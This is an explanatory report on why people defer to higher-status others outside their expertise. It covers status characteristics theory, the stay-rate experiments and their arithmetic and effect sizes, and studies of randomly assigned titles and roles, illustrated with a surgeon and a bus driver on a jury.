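# Why people defer to those of higher status outside their field of expertise

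## Status, power, expertise and deference

People often defer to someone of higher social standing on questions where that standing has no bearing on who is right. Sociologists and social psychologists have studied this habit since the 1950s in hospital wards, bomber crews, juries and laboratories. Suppose a surgeon and a bus driver serve on the same jury. The surgeon thinks a shopkeeper lied on the witness stand, and the driver thinks she told the truth. Both heard the same testimony, neither has met the shopkeeper, and neither job trains people to detect lies. After a few minutes, the driver says the surgeon is probably right.

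He may say so because he respects surgeons, has heard a good argument from this one, or wants to end the conversation. People don't separate these reasons in everyday speech, and the terms researchers use are not much clearer. In *Power, status, and hierarchy*, their introduction to a collection of 48 review articles, Van Kleef and Cheng (2020) complain that researchers in different fields use "power", "status", "prestige" and "leadership" in different senses. These terms therefore need to be defined first.

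### Five things the surgeon might have

Status is how much other people respect and esteem a person. Power is control over things that others want, or the ability to reward and punish them. Both definitions are close to those in *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008), a review of research on rank in organisations. On their account, power rests on resources that a person holds, while status depends entirely on how other people see that person. The surgeon has status in the jury room because the other jurors know her occupation and think well of it. If she never mentions her job, it gives her no status there, however good she is at it. Either way, she has no power over the driver, because she controls nothing he wants and her vote counts the same as his.

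If the driver's landlord, whom everyone in the room dislikes, took the surgeon's place, he would have power over the driver because he can raise the rent, but he would have almost no status. The driver might vote with him out of prudence without thinking any better of his judgment.

Formal authority is a right to direct others that comes with a position and that others accept as part of it. If the jurors draw lots for a foreperson who decides who speaks next and when to vote, the winner gains that authority, but the others respect her no more than before and she knows no more about the shopkeeper. Outside such simple cases, authority, power, status and expertise usually occur together. Magee and Galinsky point out that a formal position can be a source of power if it brings control over resources, and of status if it brings respect.

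Prestige is the kind of status that people give freely to someone they want to learn from or imitate. The idea comes from *The evolution of prestige* (Henrich and Gil-White, 2001), which argued that humans evolved to pick out the most successful people around them, copy them, and flatter them to stay close enough to copy well. Writers in this tradition contrast prestige with dominance, which works through intimidation. *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) treats the two as separate routes to "status". This report uses the word more narrowly, so a bully who gets his way through fear has power but may have no status. A retired footballer whom the other jurors crowd around at lunch has prestige, but no power, authority or special insight into witnesses.

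The last of the five is expertise, which means being more reliable than most people on some range of questions because of training or experience. Suppose the shopkeeper testified that she saw the defendant jump from the rear door of a moving bus. The driver knows that on this model the rear door stays locked until the bus stops. He has expertise on this point, but his job brings him little status. Of the five, only expertise bears directly on who is right. It differs from perceived competence, which is how able others judge someone to be. The surgeon's job may raise her perceived competence at spotting lies without improving her actual ability.

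None of these definitions mentions influence. Magee and Galinsky leave it out on purpose, because earlier researchers had often included it in the meaning of both status and power. If "status" already meant influence, the claim that status brings influence would be true by definition, and no experiment could test it. Van Kleef and Cheng report reasonable agreement on the concepts but mixed evidence on whether status and power have different effects, and they note that in real life the same people tend to have both. The surgeon has status, power, authority and expertise in her own hospital, so an observer who saw the nurses agree with her there could not tell which of these was responsible.

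### What counts as deference

Deference is giving another person's judgment more weight than one's own because of who that person is. One test is whether the same opinion would have swayed the driver as much if someone else had voiced it. Suppose the surgeon points out that the shopkeeper gave two different times for the same event. If the driver would have changed his mind on hearing this from anyone, the surgeon persuaded him with a good argument. If he would have dismissed the same remark from another bus driver, at least part of the change is deference. Persuasion and deference can also mix, as when he follows the argument closely only because a surgeon is making it.

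Deference in this sense can be sensible, as when jurors take the driver's word about the rear door without asking how the lock works.

Deferring to someone's judgement differs from obeying an order, which a person can carry out while thinking it foolish. The distinction is hard to see in organisations where high-ranking people also give the orders, so experimenters have tried to keep the rank and remove the command. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch (1971), in *Status Characteristics and Social Interaction*, describe a study of 180 Air Force staff sergeants, each working with an unseen partner. The experimenters presented the partner as either a captain or an airman third class, and said that he came from a unit far enough away to rule out any direct command relation. A sergeant who yielded to the captain was therefore not following an order, though habits formed over years of saluting captains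 may still have influenced him.

Following a majority is also different from deferring to status. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to judge the lengths of lines after several confederates had all given the same wrong answer. According to *The power of social influence*, a later replication, an average of 35% of the real participants went along with the group. *Quantifying compliance and acceptance through public and private social conformity* reports that about a quarter of participants stayed completely independent. Asch described the confederates as "a group of equals", so their influence came from their number and unanimity rather than their rank. If eleven jurors, including the surgeon, call the shopkeeper a liar and the driver gives in, the surgeon's status may have nothing to do with it.

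People may also say they agree without meaning it. The driver could vote with the surgeon, then tell his wife that evening that he still believes the shopkeeper. Psychologists call public agreement without a change of attitude "compliance" and a real change of mind "acceptance". Only acceptance fits the definition of deference above, because a juror who complies has kept his own judgment and hidden it.

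In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), Deutsch and Gerard distinguished two kinds of social influence by motive, objecting that most investigators had lumped different kinds together as "group" influence. Under normative influence, people conform because they want to meet others' expectations. Informational influence occurs when they treat others' judgment as evidence about the facts, and it normally leads to private acceptance, according to the textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming*. A driver who thinks "surgeons are clever, so she is probably right" is under informational influence, even if the surgeon's opinion is worthless as evidence.

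### Domains and three kinds of task

A person's domain is the range of questions on which their training or record gives reason to expect a better answer from them than from other people. A surgeon's domain includes whether a kitchen knife could have caused a wound, but not, as far as anyone can tell, whether a shopkeeper lied. The borders can be blurry. If the shopkeeper had suffered a head injury, the question of honesty would become partly medical, and the surgeon might know something useful about gaps in memory.

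Tasks fall into three kinds according to how status bears on them.

Status is relevant to some tasks because it is associated with the ability they require. Berger and colleagues give the example of a psychiatrist and a nurse discussing what is good or bad for mental health. The jurors' question about the wound is another example.

On other tasks, status may be relevant, but nobody involved knows whether it is. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment in which air crews made up a story about an ambiguous picture. People have no settled belief about whether officers are better at this than gunners. Judging whether a witness is lying looks like a similar task for a surgeon and a bus driver. The surgeon might be better at it after years of talking to anxious patients, but the driver might equally be better after years of hearing excuses for unpaid fares. On tasks like these, occupation can also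 matter most as a clue to general ability. Sociologists call a trait that people read this way a diffuse status characteristic, as opposed to a specific one, which people take as a sign of ability at a single kind of task.

Finally, status cannot be relevant to some tasks. Nobody has any ability to guess the next toss of a fair coin, so a surgeon's guess is just as likely to be right as a driver's. This makes the coin toss a useful task for experiments with appointed leaders. Berger and colleagues give a milder example, in which a professor and a student who meet on a basketball court do not expect academic rank to predict who plays better. Their example depends on what the players believe, whereas status is irrelevant to guessing a coin toss whatever anyone believes. The difference matters because people act on their beliefs, so someone who thinks that successful people are lucky might follow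 a surgeon's guess about a coin.

### The two-answer procedure and the stay rate

To measure deference, researchers need disagreements in which the other person's status varies and everything else stays the same. Their standard method goes back to Berger's laboratory and is still in use. In the original version each participant sat behind a partition at a console with buttons and lights, unable to see the partner. The experimenter gave the participant some information about the partner's status, and then the two worked through a series of rounds:

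1. The participant sees a large rectangle made up of small black and white ones, decides whether black or white covers more area, and presses a button. This is the first answer.
2. A light shows what the partner supposedly chose. The experimenter controls this signal, and on most rounds sets it to disagree.
3. The participant looks again and gives a final answer, either keeping the first one (a "stay" response) or switching to the partner's.

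The designers chose patterns so ambiguous that people picked white about half the time. They told participants that a correct answer existed, that finding it depended on an ability called "contrast sensitivity", and that this ability was unrelated to artistic or mathematical talent. They wanted a task on which status might be relevant and nobody had a prior opinion. They also stressed that using a partner's advice was legitimate and that only the final answer mattered, so that switching would not feel like cheating or weakness. The partner sends only a choice, without reasons, so participants cannot be persuaded by argument.

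The stay rate, written P(s), is the share of disagreements in which a person keeps their first answer. In a recent version by Bianchi and Walker (2026), in *Constructing Stability*, participants went through 23 rounds, but only the 20 that were staged disagreements count towards the stay rate. Someone who keeps their first answer in 13 of those 20 has a stay rate of 13/20, or 0.65.

A stay rate of 0.65 does not by itself show deference. Bianchi and Walker estimated that their participants, all white women at one American university, would have a stay rate of about 0.64 if status gave neither partner an advantage. People in this setting usually keep their own answers, but they switch fairly often even without a status difference. The evidence for deference is how far the rate moves when the partner's status changes. Bianchi and Walker gave participants and partners opposite versions of an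 invented personality label, and presented one version as typical of people who did well on an earlier puzzle. Their fitted equation implies a stay rate of about 0.79 for participants with the better label and 0.49 for those with the worse one. Out of 20 disagreements, participants would keep their own answer roughly 16 times with the better label and 10 times with the worse one.

A single person's rate is also noisy. If each disagreement were an independent draw with a 0.65 chance of staying, the standard error over 20 disagreements would be about 0.11, so two people with identical tendencies could easily score 0.55 and 0.75. Researchers therefore compare averages across groups.

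The biggest gap in the measure is probably motive, since a switch looks the same on the console whether the participant has come to believe the partner or merely wants to be agreeable. *Norm compliance affects perceptual decisions through modulation of a starting point bias* raises the same problem for conformity research generally, arguing that norms and information can produce identical choices through different mental processes. Bianchi and Walker asked participants how important it was to change an answer in order to agree, on a scale from 1 (important) to 7 (unimportant). After the first task, those with the lower-status label averaged 3.84 and those with the higher-status label 4.76. Some of the switching may therefore have been politeness, although the partner was a stranger on a screen and the setting put much less pressure on participants than a jury room would.

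The stay rate also cannot measure partial deference, because each answer is a choice between two options. A participant who keeps the first answer but goes from nearly certain to barely sure counts as unmoved. The stay rate cannot show whether yielding does any harm either, because the patterns are so ambiguous that participants have little accuracy to lose.

The procedure also misses how status affects a group before two people openly disagree. Berger and colleagues list four ways status shows up in discussion: who is asked for an opinion, who offers one, whose contributions win approval, and who changes their mind. The procedure holds the first three constant to measure the last. A bus driver on a jury who says nothing for two days because a surgeon is in the room would give no first answer to count. Jurors also have to settle on a verdict, whereas the laboratory pair can finish a round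 still divided. *Agreement as a Function of Initial Choice and Stay Response Probabilities* argues that final agreement is much more likely than disagreement in situations that meet most of this theory's conditions, and one person's stay rate does not capture that.

Bianchi and Walker excluded 34 of their 134 recruits, some for seeing through the deception and others for not taking the task seriously or not treating it as joint work. These exclusions make sense for testing a theory about people who cooperate on a task. But they also remove people who ignore their partner, so the published stay rates are probably somewhat lower than they would be if no one had been excluded.

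## How an irrelevant status comes to count as ability

Status characteristics theory is the best-known account of how differences in status become differences in influence. Berger, Cohen and Zelditch wrote an early version in *Status Characteristics and Expectation States* (1965) and published a revised one in 1972. They started from other researchers' finding that in hospitals, juries and air crews, people with higher rank outside a group had more influence inside it, even when the rank had no obvious connection with the group's task. A particularly clear example came from B-26 bomber crews who made up a story about an ambiguous picture. Although skill at flying is irrelevant to writing fiction, pilots influenced the story more than navigators did, and navigators more than gunners.

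Their explanation is that people working on a task together need some idea of whose suggestions to trust. If they have no direct evidence, they use status instead. Each person forms performance expectations, often unspoken guesses about how well each of them will do, and acts on them. Sociologists call this process status generalization.

The 1972 theory covered only two people who differed in one respect. It could predict which of them would have more influence, but not how much more. In 1977 Berger, Fisek, Norman and Zelditch published a version that handles several people with several traits and gives numerical predictions. Balkwell (1990), in *Status Characteristics & Social Interaction*, tested that version against its rivals by refitting the data from earlier experiments.

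### Which traits count, and in which groups

A trait is a status characteristic if people value one form of it above another and expect people with different forms to perform differently. Hair colour usually doesn't meet this definition, but being a chess champion does, though only as a specific status characteristic. Walker, Webster and Bianchi (2011), in *Testing the spread of status value theory*, give education as an example of a diffuse status characteristic in any society where people think college graduates can do most things better than people who stopped at high school.

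Berger and colleagues thought that beliefs about general ability grow out of narrower ones, as when people go from calling someone good at mathematics to calling him able. They suspected that this halo effect leads people to treat a famous scientist as an authority on politics, but admitted that they had no evidence for it. They did cite evidence that people of higher and lower status can share the same beliefs. In one study, 50 executives credited executives with more energy, foresight and tact than first-line supervisors, and most of the supervisors saw much the same differences.

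The theory has two main scope conditions, the circumstances in which it is meant to apply. People must want to find the right or best answer, and they must think it proper and necessary to take each other's views into account. Juries meet both conditions, and requiring a unanimous verdict enforces the second. Friends chatting at a party usually meet neither. Berger and colleagues give the example of a doctor. The theory covers her behaviour when she is treating a patient, because she will take a good idea from anyone, but not when she is taking an exam, because she wants every idea to be her own.

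### Five assumptions

The first assumption, salience, is that people take a trait into account if they differ on it or already think it relevant to their task. A surgeon's occupation is therefore salient when she works with a bus driver. When she works with another surgeon, it is salient only if the task is medical.

Balkwell checked the rule for shared traits against two experiments. In one, the experimenters told participants that two abilities went with success at the coming task, and some participants had the same level as their partner on one of them. The 1977 model fitted the results better on the assumption that participants counted the shared ability (p = 0.33) than on the assumption that they ignored it (p = 0.04; a low value means a poor fit). In the other experiment, the experimenters left open whether the shared abilities mattered, and the model fitted better on the assumption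 that participants ignored them (p = 0.43) than that they counted them (p = 0.05).

The second assumption, the burden of proof, explains most of the deference on questions unrelated to a person's status. People treat a status difference as a sign of ability at the task unless something shows that it is irrelevant. For example, they assume that the pilot's flying helps with storytelling unless someone shows that it doesn't.

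In Berger and colleagues' account, the gunner wants the crew to produce a good story, so he has a reason to work out who is better at telling one. He has never heard the pilot tell a story, but he believes that pilots are generally abler than gunners and knows of no reason why storytelling would be an exception. With nothing else to go on, he relies on that belief. He might like to think that the pilot is the worse storyteller, but this would conflict with his belief that the pilot is abler, and Berger and colleagues assume that people avoid such conflicts.

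The argument alone doesn't rule out that the gunner has no opinion about which of them tells better stories and gives both men's ideas an equal hearing.

 The burden of proof is therefore an empirical claim about what people do, and it doesn't follow from their wanting the right answer.

People assume that status reflects ability at a task unless they positively believe it is irrelevant. Merely seeing no connection isn't enough. Berger and colleagues limit the exception to traits "explicitly defined by social beliefs to be independent", such as academic rank and skill at basketball. Balkwell adds that clear signs in the situation can also show that a status is irrelevant. The surgeon's advantage over the driver should therefore disappear if a judge tells jurors that no occupation makes people better at spotting lies, but not if the judge never mentions occupations.

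Sequencing, the third assumption, covers groups whose membership changes, so it isn't needed when only two people interact. The same process repeats for each newcomer, and people keep their existing expectations when someone leaves. If an alternate juror replaces the surgeon on the third day, the remaining jurors keep the expectations they have already formed of one another.

The fourth assumption is that people combine all the salient information. They pool the information in a person's favour and the information against that person separately, then add the two totals. Within each pool, each further item adds less than it would have alone.

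The last assumption translates expectations into behaviour, from who speaks to who yields. The 1977 theory links the stay rate to expectations with a linear equation:

P(s) = m + q(eₚ − eₒ)

Here eₚ is what a person expects of himself and eₒ is what he expects of the other. The baseline m is the stay rate when the two expectations are equal, and q is how strongly a difference between them affects behaviour. Researchers estimate m and q from the data.

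### The sum for one status difference

Each expectation is a number between −1 and 1. It depends on the paths, or chains of association, that connect a person with success or failure at the task. Suppose that the surgeon and the driver are deciding whether the shopkeeper lied, and that both hold the usual beliefs about their occupations. Two paths connect the surgeon with the outcome:

- She is a surgeon, surgeons are able, able people are good at spotting lies, and people who are good at it get the answer right. This path has four links.
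- She is a surgeon, which is the opposite of a bus driver, bus drivers are less able, less able people are bad at spotting lies, and people who are bad at it get the answer wrong. This path has five links.

The five-link path also counts in her favour, because it connects failure with the kind of person she is not. Longer paths carry less weight. Bianchi and Walker use standard weights that Fisek and colleagues calculated in 1992, which are 0.1358 for four links and 0.0542 for five. The rule for combining them is the one that gives the probability of at least one of two independent events:

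1 − (1 − 0.1358)(1 − 0.0542) = 0.1826

The surgeon's expectation is therefore 0.1826 and the driver's is −0.1826. The difference between them, her expectation advantage, is 0.3653 before rounding. With Bianchi and Walker's estimates of m = 0.64 and q = 0.40, the predicted stay rates are:

- surgeon: 0.64 + 0.40 × 0.3653 = 0.79
- driver: 0.64 − 0.40 × 0.3653 = 0.49

Bianchi and Walker make two slips. They call 0.3653 one person's expectation profile, but it is the difference between two people's profiles. If it were one person's profile, the difference would be 0.73 and the predicted stay rates would be about 0.93 and 0.35, which don't match the rates they print. Their formula for the negative paths also has a wrong sign, so it gives −1.82, which is outside the possible range, instead of −0.18. Neither slip affects their predictions, because they put 0.3653 into the equation as the difference.

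However, the close match between these predictions and the observed rates is weak evidence for the path arithmetic, because Bianchi and Walker estimated m and q from the same stay rates. With only two status positions, the equation can reproduce the average at each position whatever the weights are. If the weights had produced half the expectation advantage, the estimate of q would have doubled and the predictions would have been identical. Testing the path arithmetic would require more conditions than free parameters.

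### A known skill against an irrelevant status

A skill that the task directly requires is connected to the outcome by a much shorter path than an irrelevant status is. Suppose the jurors must now decide whether a passenger could have jumped from the rear door of a moving bus. The driver knows how the door works, and people who know that get the answer right, so his path to success has two links. The surgeon's path to failure, which runs through not knowing how the door works, has three.

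The two weights above fit the formula f(i) = 1 − exp(−2.618^(2−i)), where i is the number of links. Extending the formula to shorter paths gives weights of about 0.632 for two links and 0.318 for three. Combining these gives the driver an expectation of 0.749 and the surgeon one of −0.749. The driver's advantage is 1.498, about four times what the surgeon's occupation gave her.

With q = 0.40, the driver's predicted stay rate would be 1.24, but a rate cannot exceed 1. A linear equation with q this high therefore cannot cover strong differences in skill. In a similar experiment, Walker and colleagues estimated m = 0.63 and q = 0.20, which keep the predicted rates between 0 and 1.

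If both jurors know about the driver's skill and each other's jobs, the driver has 0.749 in his favour and 0.183 against him, which leaves 0.566. The table shows what the theory then predicts.

| What the two jurors take into account | Driver's expectation | Driver's stay rate | Surgeon's stay rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only their occupations | −0.183 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Only the driver's knowledge of the door | 0.749 | 0.93 | 0.33 |
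| Both | 0.566 | 0.86 | 0.40 |

The surgeon's irrelevant status reduces the driver's advantage by about a quarter, but he still wins most of their disagreements because of his skill. In 20 disagreements, the driver would keep his answer about 17 times instead of 19, and the surgeon would keep hers 8 times instead of 7.

The model also implies that irrelevant status distorts skilled people's influence most when they have the lower status. If the driver had the higher-status job as well as the knowledge, his stay rate would rise only from 0.93 to 0.95, because a second advantage adds little to the first. When the same status difference goes against him, it lowers his stay rate by four times as much.

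All of this assumes that the surgeon is aware of what the driver knows. If he never mentions the door, she has no reason to credit him with any skill, and only their occupations count. Both the theory and its experiments deal with perceived competence, since the experimenters usually invent the "abilities" involved.

Some sociologists thought that people resolve a conflict between skill and status by ignoring the item that doesn't fit, a process they called balancing. If so, people would ignore the surgeon's occupation and the driver would keep his full 0.93. Berger, Fisek and Crosbie (1970), in *Multi-Characteristic Status Situations and the Determination of Power and Prestige Orders*, tested balancing against combining in two experiments on invented abilities. They told participants that two tests, of "meaning insight" and "relational insight", predicted success at the contrast task, then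 gave them made-up scores, such as 18 out of 20 on one test and 9 on the other. A person with mixed scores should act like someone with two high scores or two low ones if people balance, but fall in between if they combine. The first experiment clearly favoured combining.

Those experiments set one skill against another, whereas Freese and Cohen's 1973 experiment crossed a diffuse status difference with a pair of abilities, which is closer to the case of the driver. Many researchers read it as evidence that people ignore status when the abilities contradict it. Balkwell found that both models fit its results, and that combining fits somewhat better (chi-squared of 1.2 against 4.6, where lower is better and 9.5 would reject a model). Two later experiments give stronger evidence for combining, which fits the data from both well. Balancing can be rejected at the usual 5% level on the data from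 Webster and Driskell's 1978 experiment, and comes close to rejection on the data from Zelditch and colleagues' 1980 experiment.

Balkwell concluded that no published data supported balancing over combining. That seems right, although balancing fails outright in only one of the three experiments he compared. Freese and Cohen's practical finding, that contrary evidence of ability removed most of the disadvantage of low status, also holds. The combining rule predicts this result when the evidence is strong enough.

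### How large the effect is

In one of the first tests of the theory, published in 1968, James Moore had junior college students work with a partner they believed came from either a private university or a high school. The students therefore had lower status than a university partner and higher status than a high school partner, although their own education was the same in both cases. According to *Task-Groups as Self-Categories* (Oldmeadow, Platow and Foddy, 2005), they were more open to influence from the supposed university partner.

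The difference seems to have been small. Thye and Kalkhoff (2009), in *Seeing the Forest Through the Trees*, list 85 participants and 44 rounds for Moore's experiment, with m = 0.655 and q = 0.056. For a single diffuse characteristic, with the path weights used above, these values give stay rates of about 0.68 for the higher-status person and 0.63 for the lower, a gap of less than one disagreement in 20.

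Later experiments vary a great deal. In *Expectation States Theory and Research*, the first formal meta-analysis of this work, Kalkhoff and Thye (2006) found that the results of 26 experiments depended on things the theory treats as unimportant, including the use of video or computers, the number of participants and the number of rounds.

The 28 experiments in their 2009 update all give positive estimates of q, which is good evidence about the direction of the effect, although published experiments may give too favourable a picture. The estimates range from 0.005 to 0.220, with a median of about 0.095. At the median, one diffuse status difference would make the two partners' stay rates differ by about 0.07, or between one and two disagreements in 20. Bianchi and Walker's 0.40 is nearly double the highest of these estimates, so their gap of almost 0.30 is a poor guide to the usual size.

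In the update, sample size and number of rounds no longer had a significant effect, but the equipment still did. Compared with the original version, values of q were about 0.04 higher in experiments where partners introduced themselves over closed-circuit television, and about 0.05 lower in one computerised version. These differences are large, given that the median was 0.095. Thye and Kalkhoff also found significant variation that none of their measures explained. The equation therefore can't give a general figure for how much people defer to status, even among students who sit the same kind of test.

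### Whether the experiments build in the result

Experimenters usually drop participants who don't meet the scope conditions. A critic could say that experimenters are therefore selecting people who defer and then reporting deference as a finding.

The objection is partly right, but it applies more to the baseline, m, than to the effect of status, q. Selecting good listeners should lower m, but a status effect requires participants to yield more to some partners than to others. Thye and Kalkhoff tested whether exclusion rates were related to m or q across the 24 experiments with usable rates. Excluding an extra quarter of participants was associated with an m about 0.07 lower and no detectable change in q.

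Oldmeadow and colleagues found something similar among 42 students who were not told of any status difference between themselves and their partners. Those who rated their partner's decisions as more important to consider tended to have lower stay rates (r = −0.57). But the students gave these ratings after the task, so they may only have been describing how often they had switched.

The null result for q is also weak evidence, because its margin of error is so wide that excluding an extra quarter of participants could raise or lower q by about 0.05, half of a typical value. The experiments that excluded nobody are better evidence. The study of Air Force sergeants kept all 180 participants and still produced a q of 0.060. An experiment by Driskell and Webster in 1997 kept all 114 and produced 0.152. Exclusion therefore doesn't create the effect, though it may enlarge it.

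Exclusions would enlarge the gap between high- and low-status conditions most if experimenters excluded more people from one side than from the other. In the experiment by Walker and colleagues, 19 of 120 participants were excluded, 14 of them from the two low-status conditions. The most common reason (10 of the 19) was failure to take the partner into account. If the excluded low-status participants had mostly kept their own answers, excluding them lowered the low-status average and widened the gap. The exclusion criteria don't prevent this, because one of them requires that a participant report having changed her behaviour, which is close to the outcome that the experiment measures. The meta-analysis couldn't have detected such an imbalance, because a study's overall exclusion rate doesn't show it. Bianchi and Walker, who excluded a larger share of their participants, report no systematic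 difference between conditions.

The scope conditions limit where the published estimates apply. Someone who ignores every partner never changes an answer (a stay rate of 1), whatever the partner's status, so a sample with many such people would show a smaller effect. The estimates therefore describe people who listen to each other, as jurors have to, and may overstate the effect where people are free to walk away. Walker and colleagues describe the conditions as sufficient for status generalization but not necessary, and cite research in which people showed status effects while judging application files, with no partner to consult.

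## Do randomly assigned labels make people seem more competent?

People may see more ability in a surgeon than in a bus driver partly because surgeons are better at many things. Studies of real status have trouble separating this difference in ability from the effect of status itself. In *Status in experimentally produced groups*, Sherif, White and Harvey let a ranking develop in two small groups that worked towards shared goals. A person's rank influenced how other members estimated their performance. But people may have risen in the ranking because they were capable, so the higher estimates may have been partly deserved.

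If titles are assigned at random, people who get the higher title are no more competent on average than those who don't, so any difference in how competent they seem must come from the title or something that came with it. Most of the well-known experiments gave people something besides the title, which makes the results harder to interpret than they look.

### Three kinds of arbitrary label

Suppose that two temporary workers, Ana and Ben, start at an office on the same morning, and that chance gives Ana the better label.

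A manager could give Ana or Ben a bare title by tossing a coin in front of the other staff and calling the winner "senior assistant", while leaving pay, desks and duties the same. If Ana wins and the others then think she is brighter than Ben, the title alone is responsible.

In a random role, the coin toss also decides who reads the client files and hands out the work. By lunchtime Ana can answer questions that Ben can't, and her colleagues have watched her give instructions all morning. They may think she is more competent because of her title, how she has been acting, or what she has learned.

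Or the manager could give them both a fake personality test, announce that Ana is a "type S" and Ben a "type Q", and add that type S people have always done better in this office. The manager assigns the types at random, but the staff don't know that, and the claim about ability gives them a reason to expect more of Ana.

Researchers call all of these labels arbitrary, but only the bare title shows what a label does by itself.

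### Bare titles

There is little evidence on the effect of titles alone. In the best-known study, *Effect of Arbitrarily Assigned Status Labels on Self-Perceptions and Social Perceptions* (1986), Sande, Ellard and Ross argued that a status label changes how people see themselves and each other even when experimenters assign it arbitrarily. They called this the mere position effect.

When titles are assigned at random, ratings by the person with the worse title are better evidence than self-ratings by the person with the better one. Someone who has just received the better title has an obvious motive to think it fits, so their self-ratings could rise out of vanity. The person with the worse title gains nothing by rating the other as more competent. If they do so anyway, they may be treating the title as a sign of ability, or they may want to believe that positions go to people who deserve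 them.

The experimenters assigned the titles arbitrarily, but the participants may not have believed that. A student who receives a title in a psychology laboratory may well suspect that the psychologists had a reason for it. No independent group seems to have repeated the study directly, so the mere position effect is plausible but has rather little evidence to support it.

One experiment did tell raters that a label was partly arbitrary. In *Effects of Arbitrarily Placed Category Boundaries on Similarity Judgments*, Rothbart, Davis-Stitt and Hill gave people composite scores for job applicants and sorted the applicants into "Ideal", "Acceptable" and "Marginal". They described the cut-offs as arbitrary and moved them between conditions, so the same two applicants sometimes shared a label and sometimes didn't. Raters judged two applicants as more alike when they shared a label. Suppose two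 applicants scored 78 and 82. Only one would be Ideal with a cut-off at 80, and both would be with a cut-off at 75, but their scores would still be four points apart.

This is fairly good evidence that people use a boundary even when they know it is arbitrary. But the raters were judging similarity, not competence. Unlike labels assigned by coin toss, these labels also carried real information, since an Ideal applicant did outscore a Marginal one.

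A bare label may also change the person who carries it. In *Submitting to the Follower Label*, participants whom the experimenters labelled followers reported less positive feeling and, in turn, fewer "extra-role" behaviours, which are useful things people do beyond what their job requires. If Ben's colleagues rate him as less able after a week as the junior assistant, they might be describing a real change in his work that the label caused.

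### Roles that come with an advantage

Ross, Amabile and Steinmetz (1977) ran the classic study of randomly assigned roles, *Social Roles, Social Control, and Biases in Social-Perception Processes*. They recruited 36 pairs of Stanford students and used a draw to decide who in each pair would be the questioner and who the contestant. In 24 of the pairs, the questioner wrote ten difficult questions on any subject they knew about. The contestant typically answered about four correctly.

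Both students then rated their own and their partner's general knowledge on a 100-point scale, where 50 represented the average Stanford student. In a second experiment, observers watched re-enactments of the quiz and gave the same ratings.

| Who gave the rating | Questioner's knowledge | Contestant's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Questioners | 53.5 | 50.6 |
| Contestants | 66.8 | 41.3 |
| Observers | 82.1 | 48.9 |

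The roles were assigned by an open draw, so the contestants knew they were random. They still rated the questioner about 25 points above themselves. Questioners rated themselves and the contestants almost equally, presumably because they knew how many subjects they had avoided. The contestants and observers saw only the ten things the questioner did know.

In the other 12 pairs, which served as a control, the questioner read out questions that someone else had written, and contestants rated themselves and the questioner within a few points of each other. This is close to a test of the title alone, because the questioner still ran the quiz but no longer chose the subjects. Most of the questioner's advantage disappeared. Twelve pairs is a small sample, but the result suggests that people were reacting mainly to a display of knowledge that the role made easy, and only slightly, if at all, to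 the word "questioner".

A careful observer should have learned very little from that display. Suppose 95% of unusually knowledgeable students can write ten questions that a partner mostly can't answer, and 90% of ordinary students can too. Seeing someone do it multiplies the odds that he is unusually knowledgeable by 95/90, or about 1.06. An observer who first put the chance at 20% should raise it to about 21%. The percentages are invented, but any realistic ones would give a similar answer, because almost everybody knows ten obscure things.

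Psychologists call this kind of mistake the correspondence bias, the tendency to read behaviour as a sign of what someone is like and give too little weight to the situation that produced it. The quiz became a standard way of studying this bias. Block and Funder (1986), in *Social Roles and Social Perception*, found the effect again among adolescents. Russell (1992), in *The Correspondence Bias*, varied where the questions came from and how many the contestant got right, to look for conditions that would weaken the effect. Of the three older studies in this section, the quiz study has by far the best record of reuse.

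In *How Work Roles Influence Perceptions* (1985), Humphrey set up a simulated office and assigned participants to be managers or clerks by a visibly random procedure. The managers read manuals about their duties while the experimenter showed the clerks the mailboxes and the filing system. For two hours, the managers did fairly skilled work and directed the clerks, who did repetitive jobs with little freedom. Afterwards, managers and clerks rated themselves and each other on leadership, intelligence, hard work, assertiveness, supportiveness and likely future success.

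Managers rated their fellow managers above the clerks on every trait. Clerks rated the managers above their fellow clerks on every trait except hard work. Loyalty to one's own group could explain the managers' ratings, but not the clerks'. After two hours of sorting paper, the clerks had direct evidence of how hard clerks worked, and the managers' higher position didn't override it.

The office study is weak evidence about labels, however, because the managers had more than a title. They also had manuals, better tasks, the right to give orders and more chances to look clever. In *The Effects of Status Differentiation on Nonverbal Behavior*, Leffler, Gillespie and Conaty (1982) randomly made one member of each pair a teacher and the other a student, then reversed the roles with the same partners. Their nonverbal behaviour, and so what an onlooker would see, changed with the role. Since the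 same people played both parts, their personalities can't account for the change.

Humphrey's design is therefore better evidence about organisations than about titles. Real job titles nearly always come with information and interesting work, so people in most workplaces encounter all three together. *The Ubiquity and Potency of Labeling in Organizations*, Humphrey's later essay with Blake Ashforth, argues that labels are "inherently arbitrary" but that people come to treat them as objective descriptions. The simulated office results fit that account, though no independent laboratory seems to have repeated the experiment.

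### How a meaningless category gains status

Researchers have used experiments with categories to study how a difference that means nothing at first can lead people to see some as more able than others. In 1991, the sociologist Cecilia Ridgeway proposed an explanation now called status construction theory. Suppose that people belong to one of two categories, A and B, and that As tend to be richer. When an A and a B who differ in wealth work together, which Ridgeway calls a "doubly dissimilar" encounter, the richer person, usually the A, tends to lead and the poorer one to follow. After enough of these encounters, people come to associate leading with being an A, and they expect more of As in general, including poor ones.

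In *How Do Status Beliefs Develop?*, Ridgeway and colleagues (1998) paired participants with partners who differed from them in an invented category and in resources. Participants came to believe that most people would rank the better-off category higher, even when they belonged to the other one. Bianchi and Walker add that the theory also predicts people will see members of the lower category as more expressive and likeable.

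According to Walker and colleagues, participants still formed beliefs about the two categories when a 2000 follow-up by Ridgeway and Erickson left out the resource difference and only arranged for some participants to end up in a higher position in the interaction than others. In a second experiment, participants formed beliefs about their own category just from watching other people interact. These experiments resemble the quiz, except that participants drew conclusions about a whole category as well as a single person. Koenig and Eagly (2014) apply the same reasoning to real social groups: people see members of a group in certain roles and take the behaviour those roles call for as a sign of what the group is like.

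In a second theory, Berger and Fişek propose that a neutral category can gain status value, the esteem attached to one form of a trait over another, without any interaction between people. The value spreads to the category from anything people already value and see as connected with it. Walker and colleagues ran the first tests, using a method from Ridgeway's work. Participants saw pairs of paintings, one by Paul Klee and one by Wassily Kandinsky, and said which they preferred. The experimenters had invented two patterns of preference, S2 and Q2, and told each woman that her choices fitted one and her partner's fitted the other.

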